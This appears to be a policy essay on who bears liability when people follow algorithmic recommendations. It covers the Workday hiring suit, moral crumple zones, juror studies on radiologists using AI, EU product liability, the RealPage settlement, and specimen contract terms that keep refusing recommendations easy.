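Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin (2024) ruled in July that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and found that Mobley had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination. The surviving federal claims alleged disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

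The agency theory depends on what the employers handed over. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court relied heavily on how much decision-making authority the software allegedly had, and found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a column the employer chose would be much harder to describe as an agent.

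In one of Mobley's examples, he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. A recruiter probably didn't read his application in that time, but the speed doesn't show whose rule led to the rejection. The rejection could have come from Workday's model or from a simple question the employer had set, such as whether the applicant had a particular licence. To find out which, an assessor needs the settings for that vacancy and the log entry for the rejection.

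An employer remains liable when it delegates functions such as hiring, as Lin made explicit. The agency theory adds a second party for an applicant to sue.

In June 2026 Lin went further under California law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent had to depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she rejected this because California law makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Applicants who lived outside California could also sue under that law, since Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state.

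A larger dispute is whether thousands of applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that whether the software disadvantaged older applicants could be answered with evidence common to the group, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to its recommendations.

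That reasoning works for deciding whether the recommendations were biased, but less well for deciding who missed out on a job because of them. Suppose the software grades older applicants too low at two companies. The first rejects everyone below a certain grade, while the second reads every application and largely ignores the grades. The same bias does far more damage at the first company. Records of how closely each company followed the grades could distinguish the two cases, if they cover unopened applications as well as opened ones.

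Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. According to HR Dive, Workday pointed to two federal appeals courts that had reached the same conclusion. Judge Lin ruled for the applicants and later refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the case concerns three features built by two companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored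 the applicants in the age group.

Workday's argument that its customers configure the software is a serious one. If an employer wrote a careless job description and told the software to hide everyone with a low grade, much of the responsibility belongs to the employer. But if most employers kept the default settings, Workday controlled more than it suggests. It may also have known more than its customers, because a supplier with thousands of customers can see a pattern across all of them that no single employer could detect.

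Heavy reliance on the recommendations also strengthens the case against the supplier, as it did with SCHUFA's credit scores. But a different party may be responsible, depending on the law involved. In the *Lokken* case over nursing-home care, the surviving claims rest on what an insurer promised its members, so the insurer has to answer for them even if the tool's designers contributed to the harm.

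### How the user ends up with the blame

The user is usually the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over what a system did takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

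One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misread the situation and stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly in a confusing emergency, after careers in which automation had done most of the flying and left them little practice at doing it by hand. Blaming the crash only on "pilot error" ignores the role of the people who designed that arrangement.

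A person is in a moral crumple zone when they take more blame for an outcome than their control over it justifies. A doctor who has plenty of time, good information and no pressure to agree, but approves a recommendation without reading it, is not in one, because the doctor had real control and failed to use it. An adherence target widens the gap between blame and control by making recommendations harder to refuse while leaving the user responsible for the decision.

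Experiments with mock jurors suggest users are right to worry about disagreeing with AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written account of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Their *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) varied the AI result reported for the same scan. When the AI had found the bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

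The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's finding is still relevant because it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker the more often the AI raises false alarms, and telling participants about those false alarms helped the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case. The participants read short summaries and decided alone, so the effect might be smaller among real jurors, who would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

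In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). When the AI had recommended standard care, accepting the advice lowered the doctor's risk of liability. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection. A doctor who gets unusual advice therefore can't count on being judged favourably for either choice.

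A log of overrides makes this problem worse because it preserves the evidence that affected Bernstein's participants. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans for a possible bleed, and 500 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist rejects 490 of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10 of the correct flags. The radiologist was right in 98% of the overrides. But the patients who sue will come from the other 2%, and their lawyers can show a jury a timestamped entry in which the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it.

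The 490 correct overrides spared patients needless scans and worry, but patients are unlikely to sue over an unnecessary scan. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept doubtful flags, even without an adherence target. A hospital that shows radiologists their override rates adds to that pressure. If the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it after four seconds, the same log can be evidence that the radiologist was careless.

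Logs can also protect users, so they are worth keeping. An entry with a sensible reason and a realistic reviewing time shows that someone thought about the case. The rest of the log can show the jury how often the radiologist was right to override the AI. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants found against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with about half when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Recording a first judgment therefore seems to protect the user as well as helping an assessor measure the tool's influence.

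The user's lawyer should also ask for the caseloads and emails that show how much pressure the user was under. If the hospital keeps override records for years but deletes emails after 90 days, the remaining records will make the user look more responsible than they were.

### Product liability and contracts that shift the risk

A new EU product liability directive gives people injured by software a more direct claim against its supplier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless.

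Several of its rules matter for tools that give advice. A court can order a supplier to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if that is likely. The supplier's liability to a patient doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the injury.

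A supplier can still argue that its tool worked as well as anyone could expect and that the doctor's decision caused the harm. Adherence tracking could undermine that defence, because courts judge a product partly by how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A supplier whose dashboard shows doctors accepting 97% of recommendations within seconds will struggle to argue that it expected them to check each one, especially if its own account staff asked for that acceptance rate.

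The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a tenant who paid too much rent or an applicant who never got an interview can't claim under it. The older rules will continue to apply to products already on the market, although a substantial software update may bring a tool under the new ones.

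Contracts can shift much of the liability back to the deploying organisation. In a 2009 article in the medical journal JAMA, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how "hold harmless" clauses did this for American health-record software. Hospitals and clinicians took on liability for harm involving the software even when they had followed the supplier's instructions. Suppliers justified this by describing clinicians as "learned intermediaries", experts who should notice the software's mistakes. That justification is hard to accept when a supplier also presses those experts to agree with the software.

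In a typical contract, the customer agrees that it makes all decisions and must check the output. The contract also caps what the supplier pays if something goes wrong, often at a year's fees, and may include an indemnity that requires the customer to cover claims against the supplier. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a tool, and a patient wins $3 million from the hospital over an error that was mostly the supplier's fault. With a cap of one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the supplier, so it bears at least $2.8 million.

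There are good reasons for some of this. The hospital chooses its staff, knows its patients and can decide where to use the tool. A small supplier with 500 hospital customers might be unable to insure itself against every bad outcome, and unlimited liability could keep useful tools off the market. But those reasons apply to risks the hospital can control. They don't justify making the hospital pay for a fault the supplier knew about and didn't disclose, or for pressure from the supplier's staff.

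Under the new directive, a supplier also can't use its contract with the hospital to exclude or limit its liability to an injured patient. An assessor should therefore read the contract's liability clauses as evidence of who pays in the end. The assessor should also compare them with what the supplier does, because a clause can make the hospital solely responsible for every decision even if the hospital didn't have sole control.

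### A missed brain bleed

Suppose a supplier earns a fee for each head scan its tool marks "bleed" or "no bleed". The supplier has learned from users at other hospitals that the tool misses small bleeds on one model of scanner. It plans to fix this in the next release but doesn't warn anyone. Its account manager then persuades a hospital that uses those scanners to set a 97% target for agreement with the tool.

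The hospital allows three minutes per scan and asks radiologists to explain why they override the tool, but not why they accept its result. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on a scan that the tool has marked "no bleed". She has already overridden the tool several times that week, and accepts the result after 50 seconds. The patient goes home and suffers permanent brain damage.

| | Controlled | Knew | Gained | Answers for |
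|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The tool, its warnings and the advice to set a target | That the tool missed small bleeds on this scanner | More fees as the hospital processed more scans | Hiding a known fault, and promoting a target that made users less likely to catch it |
| Hospital | The target, the time per scan and the rule on explanations | That overriding took more effort than accepting, but not that the tool had this fault | More scans per shift | Adopting the target without testing whether radiologists still caught errors |
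| Radiologist | The final report on this scan | That there was a shadow, but not that the tool had this fault | A few minutes, and a better agreement figure | Accepting a result she doubted, with less blame because of the target and the workload |

Small changes in the facts would change these answers. If the supplier had warned the hospital in March but the hospital had never told its radiologists, the hospital would answer for most of the failure to warn. If the radiologist had been working a quiet evening with no target, she would have much less excuse. If no competent radiologist could have seen the bleed, she might have nothing to answer for, even though the log would still list "no bleed" under her name.

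## Set terms that keep refusal possible

The hospital could have prevented much of this when it bought the tool. Its contract could have required the supplier to report known faults and barred the account manager from proposing targets. The hospital could also have refused to set a target.

The judgment that ended the federal government's case against RealPage in May 2026 is the most specific public model for such terms. The Department of Justice had submitted the text for approval six months earlier as its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The version the court entered may differ, so it is worth checking before copying a clause.

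### What the RealPage judgment requires

Under the proposed text, RealPage may offer auto-acceptance only if the customer has to set the limits individually, including the largest rise or fall in rent. The US Department of Justice's summary of this rule says a landlord must set the limits, while its detailed explanation says landlords must be able to. A setup screen with 3% already filled in would break the first version but might satisfy the second. Because people often keep defaults, a buyer should insist on fields that start blank. The judgment also doesn't cap the limits or require anyone to revisit them, so a landlord can still enter 8% a week at an advisor's suggestion and never review it.

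Under another rule, the software's own limit on how far a recommendation can move in a day must be the same for rises and falls, and the customer chooses the percentage. If software could raise a $2,000 rent by 4% in a day but lower it by only 1%, a mistaken 4% rise on Monday would take until Friday to undo. Recommendations must also be able to go as far below the competitors' price range as above it, which addresses the one-sided floor in the government's complaint.

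Under the broadest rule, the product may not prohibit, disincentivize or impede "in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a recommendation. That seems to rule out a process in which accepting every recommendation takes one click and refusing them all takes 24 minutes. But landlords are still allowed to use the software to record why their staff refused. A landlord could therefore keep requiring staff to explain every refusal but no acceptances, as long as the requirement comes from the landlord and not the product.

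RealPage also may not require customers to accept recommendations, reward them for accepting, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept. Its advisors can still discuss prices with individual customers, using public data or the customer's own, and nothing in the text prevents an advisor from calling a manager to argue that a refusal was a mistake.

The judgment binds RealPage, so a landlord can still set its managers an adherence target. The government has imposed some duties on landlords through separate settlements. The Department of Justice says its proposed settlement with Greystar, the largest American landlord, would require the company to accept a court-appointed monitor if it used another company's pricing algorithm that had not been certified under the settlement. Nobody imposes such duties on a hospital or insurer that buys a tool, so it has to write them into its own policies.

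RealPage must pay for a monitor chosen by the government and approved by the court. The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the software's code and see how the models are trained, and employees may talk to the monitor without reprisal. RealPage's compliance officer must also audit the software's features regularly. That audit doesn't cover the ban on rewards for acceptance, but the company's general counsel must certify compliance with the ban every year under penalty of perjury. The monitor's reports go to the government and normally stay confidential, so renters won't learn from them how often landlords refuse the software's recommendations.

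The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. During the first five years, the government can reopen the case if it decides the terms have not worked.

### Critics of the settlement

Americans for Financial Reform's *Trump’s DOJ Lets RealPage Off the Hook for Driving Up Rents* (2025) objected that RealPage would pay no fine and admit no guilt. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

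The most detailed criticism came from the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition. It argued that recommendations can raise rents even when landlords refuse them, and that the gap between the recommended and final price is a better measure of the software's influence than the acceptance rate. In its example, RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in an area, and each landlord, expecting the others to have received similar advice, raises rents by 10%. A $2,000 flat then rents for $2,200 instead of the recommended $2,400, and under RealPage's 1% rule every landlord has refused the recommendation, even though it led them to raise rents.

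The institute also pointed out that a landlord can still enter data it has gathered about competitors, and that RealPage can use those data to calculate that landlord's prices. It also suggested that RealPage can train its models on those data, but the proposed text forbids that. It asked for an expert monitor and for the government to track rents in the affected areas.

The Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) answered eight comments and defended the settlement. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the government told the court the deal fully resolves the problem. The government's strongest argument is that most confidential data from competitors can no longer enter the calculation, so a recommendation that influences a landlord does less to align prices. The power to reopen the case also partly meets the request to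 keep watching rents. But the monitor's listed duties concern whether RealPage obeys the terms, and rents could rise as the institute fears even if RealPage obeys them all.

A right to refuse recommendations must be paired with measurement, so the buyer's contract should require the supplier to report any differences between its recommendations and the final decisions.

### Where persuasion ends and coercion begins

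California has gone further than a settlement with one company. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price or "commercial terms", such as how much of a product to supply. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices.

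The California law applies even when the data are public, so RealPage can't avoid it by switching to public rents. The law also counts wages as prices, so it could cover software that advises rival employers on pay. It wouldn't cover most of the tools hospitals use to give medical advice, because those don't recommend prices or commercial terms based on competitors' data.

The law doesn't define "coerce". One test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay *Coercion* distinguished threats from offers by whether the other person would end up worse off than in the normal course of events. By that test, an advisor who calls a landlord with evidence that its rents are too low is persuading, because the landlord can hang up and lose nothing.

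A discount for customers who accept 90% of recommendations may penalize those who don't, depending on the starting price. Suppose a landlord pays $10,000 a year for the software. If the supplier cuts the fee to $8,000 for landlords who reach 90%, those who refuse more often are no worse off than before. If it raises the fee to $12,000 and then takes $2,000 off for landlords who reach 90%, the rest pay $2,000 more than before for refusing.

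A threat to cancel the licence of a landlord that rejects too many recommendations is much easier to call coercion, especially if changing suppliers would take months. The same is true of software that blocks the landlord's own price until the supplier's advisor agrees. The hard cases involve small burdens that add up, such as having to give a reason for every refusal, a call from an advisor and a report to head office. A court could reasonably see each as a nuisance and still find that together they left the landlord no practical choice.

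The law may not help the property manager. It appears to target pressure between businesses, and a landlord that orders its own employee to follow the software could argue that it is setting its own prices. An assessor should therefore ask separately what the landlord and the manager would each lose by refusing a recommendation.

A contract can avoid these arguments by using the wording of the RealPage judgment. "Impedes in any way" covers small burdens, and the ban on incentives covers real discounts as well as disguised penalties, so the buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone was coerced.

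### Effort and reasons

The simplest safeguard is to make refusing take no more effort than accepting, whether users handle recommendations singly or in batches. Users then have one less reason to accept bad advice. However, equal effort can be wrong when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A hospital, for example, has good reason to make a warning about a fatal allergy harder to dismiss than to follow. The contract can allow such exceptions if someone lists them, gives the evidence for each and reviews the list every year.

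Requiring reasons is harder to judge, because there is good evidence that it can work. In a trial published in JAMA in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions at 47 American primary care practices. One was a prompt that asked clinicians to justify prescribing an antibiotic against guidelines and put their justification in the patient's record. The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices, so the prompt seems to account for about seven percentage points of the drop.

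Asking for reasons could also curb prejudice. A manager who passes over a highly rated applicant on a hunch may reconsider if they have to write it down. In the hiring-test study, managers who made more exceptions got worse results, and the car-parts buyers' overrides lost money overall, so some overrides deserve a challenge.

But Meeker's clinicians had to explain departures from a medical guideline on prescriptions that rarely help the patient. A rent forecast or a predicted discharge date doesn't have the authority of a medical guideline. It also matters who reads the explanation. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy. When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards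 that view. A property manager who has to justify a refusal to the supplier's own advisor knows that the advisor favours the recommendation, and may lean towards accepting it as a result.

The reader should therefore have no stake in the answer, and users should have to give reasons for some acceptances too. Suppose users accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations and refuse 50. If the organisation asks about a random tenth of each, it gets 100 explanations, and both choices have the same chance of being questioned. Asking about every refusal and 50 random acceptances also produces 100 explanations, but a user who refuses is then certain to be asked, while one who accepts has about a 5% chance.

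The drawback is that only five refusals come with a reason, and refusals are the best clues to the tool's faults. An optional comment box would recover some of the missing reasons, particularly if the supplier's engineers receive the comments without the user's name. If the tool is new and the organisation mainly wants to find faults, it may be worth asking for a reason for every refusal until a fixed date a few months away.

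The main drawbacks of recording the user's own judgment before the advice appears are the time it takes and the risk of careless first answers. Most customers also can't hide a recommendation unless the software has a setting for it, so the contract should require that setting and let the customer choose which cases it applies to.

### Appraisals and fees

Keeping adherence data out of individual appraisals removes doctors' most direct reason to accept advice they doubt. The hospital might then miss a doctor who dismisses every alert unread. To catch this, it can let a quality officer outside the doctor's line of management see individual figures. If a figure looks odd, the officer reviews some of the doctor's cases and reports the findings to the doctor's boss without disclosing the figure.

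The supplier's fee needs the same attention, even if it isn't tied to adherence. Suppose a supplier receives 20% of whatever an insurer saves on nursing-home care, and a day costs $500. Every day that a case manager adds beyond the prediction costs the supplier $100. A flat fee removes the incentive to shorten stays, but pays the same for a useless tool. Paying for results can be a fair compromise if those results also benefit the person affected. For example, the supplier could be paid for each patient who goes home and doesn't return to hospital within 30 days. This arrangement would still need checking, since the supplier could profit by steering the sickest patients elsewhere.

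The buyer should also ask how the supplier pays its account staff. A bonus for contract renewals can have much the same effect as a bonus for adherence if staff believe that customers with high adherence renew.

### Access to logs and tests of users

Most of these terms do little if only the supplier can check whether they are followed. Logs contain personal information about patients and staff, and a supplier's software may contain real trade secrets. The RealPage judgment shows that both concerns can be handled, since the monitor can inspect the code under confidentiality rules. A private buyer can ask for much less than code inspection, such as a complete export of its own log that it can give to an auditor without the supplier's permission. The export should include ignored, withdrawn and automatically accepted recommendations. For tools that affect the public, the buyer should also publish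 totals.

Planted-error tests need a contract term because the customer usually can't insert a false recommendation into the supplier's software, and the licence may forbid tampering. The supplier should have to provide a safe way to run the test, but the customer should choose the errors, because a supplier could choose easy ones. The tests take staff time and can annoy people who feel tricked, so twice a year may be enough for a low-risk tool. Running one before the tool goes live would give a private buyer the main benefit of Green's proposal, which is evidence that the oversight works before anyone relies on it.

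A small clinic may not be able to negotiate all of this with a large supplier. It can still keep adherence out of appraisals, ask about acceptances and refuse to set a target without the supplier's consent. If it can win only one concession, full access to its own log is probably the most valuable, because it can use the log to check most of the others.

### A specimen set of terms

The numbers in this specimen are starting points, which a hospital might tighten and a retailer relax.

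| Term | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| **Effort.** Refusing takes no more steps than accepting, singly or in bulk. A schedule lists any exceptions and the evidence for them. | Refusing takes twice as long. Users accept advice and then quietly reverse it. |
| **Auto-acceptance.** It stays off until the customer enters its own limits, including a cap on total change since a named person last reviewed the case. Anything over a limit waits for that person. | Most sites use the figure the supplier suggested. The reviewer has changed nothing in three months. |
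| **Reasons.** The customer asks for reasons for the same random share of acceptances and refusals. The supplier does not judge them. | The reasons are identical or blank. Nobody has ever questioned an acceptance. |
| **First judgment.** The software can hide its advice until the user records an answer, in cases the customer selects. | First answers take two seconds, or begin to match the advice almost exactly. |
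| **Appraisal.** Nobody uses an individual's adherence rate in decisions on pay, workload, promotion or discipline. | Managers quote percentages to staff. Acceptances jump at the end of the month. |
| **Supplier's pay.** Neither the supplier's fee nor its staff's bonuses depend on adherence. The supplier discloses any payment from a third party that gains from the advice. | Account staff bring adherence charts to renewal meetings, or propose a target. |
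| **Logs.** The customer can export every recommendation, response, withdrawal and change of settings, and give them to an auditor or regulator. It keeps related emails for as long as the log. | An export takes weeks. It shows final decisions but no withdrawn refusals. |
| **Influence.** Every quarter the supplier reports the gaps between its recommendations and the final decisions, by type of case. | The supplier reports one percentage, or changes its definition of "followed". |
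| **Testing.** The customer plants errors before launch and twice a year afterwards, at normal workloads, with a pass mark set beforehand. If users fail, the customer stops counting their review as a safeguard until they pass. | Tests happen on quiet days. The pass mark falls after a bad result. |
| **Faults.** The supplier reports any known fault within five working days, and the customer tells its users. The cap on the supplier's liability does not cover faults it hid or pressure from its staff. | A user discovers a fault that the supplier had already discussed with another customer. |
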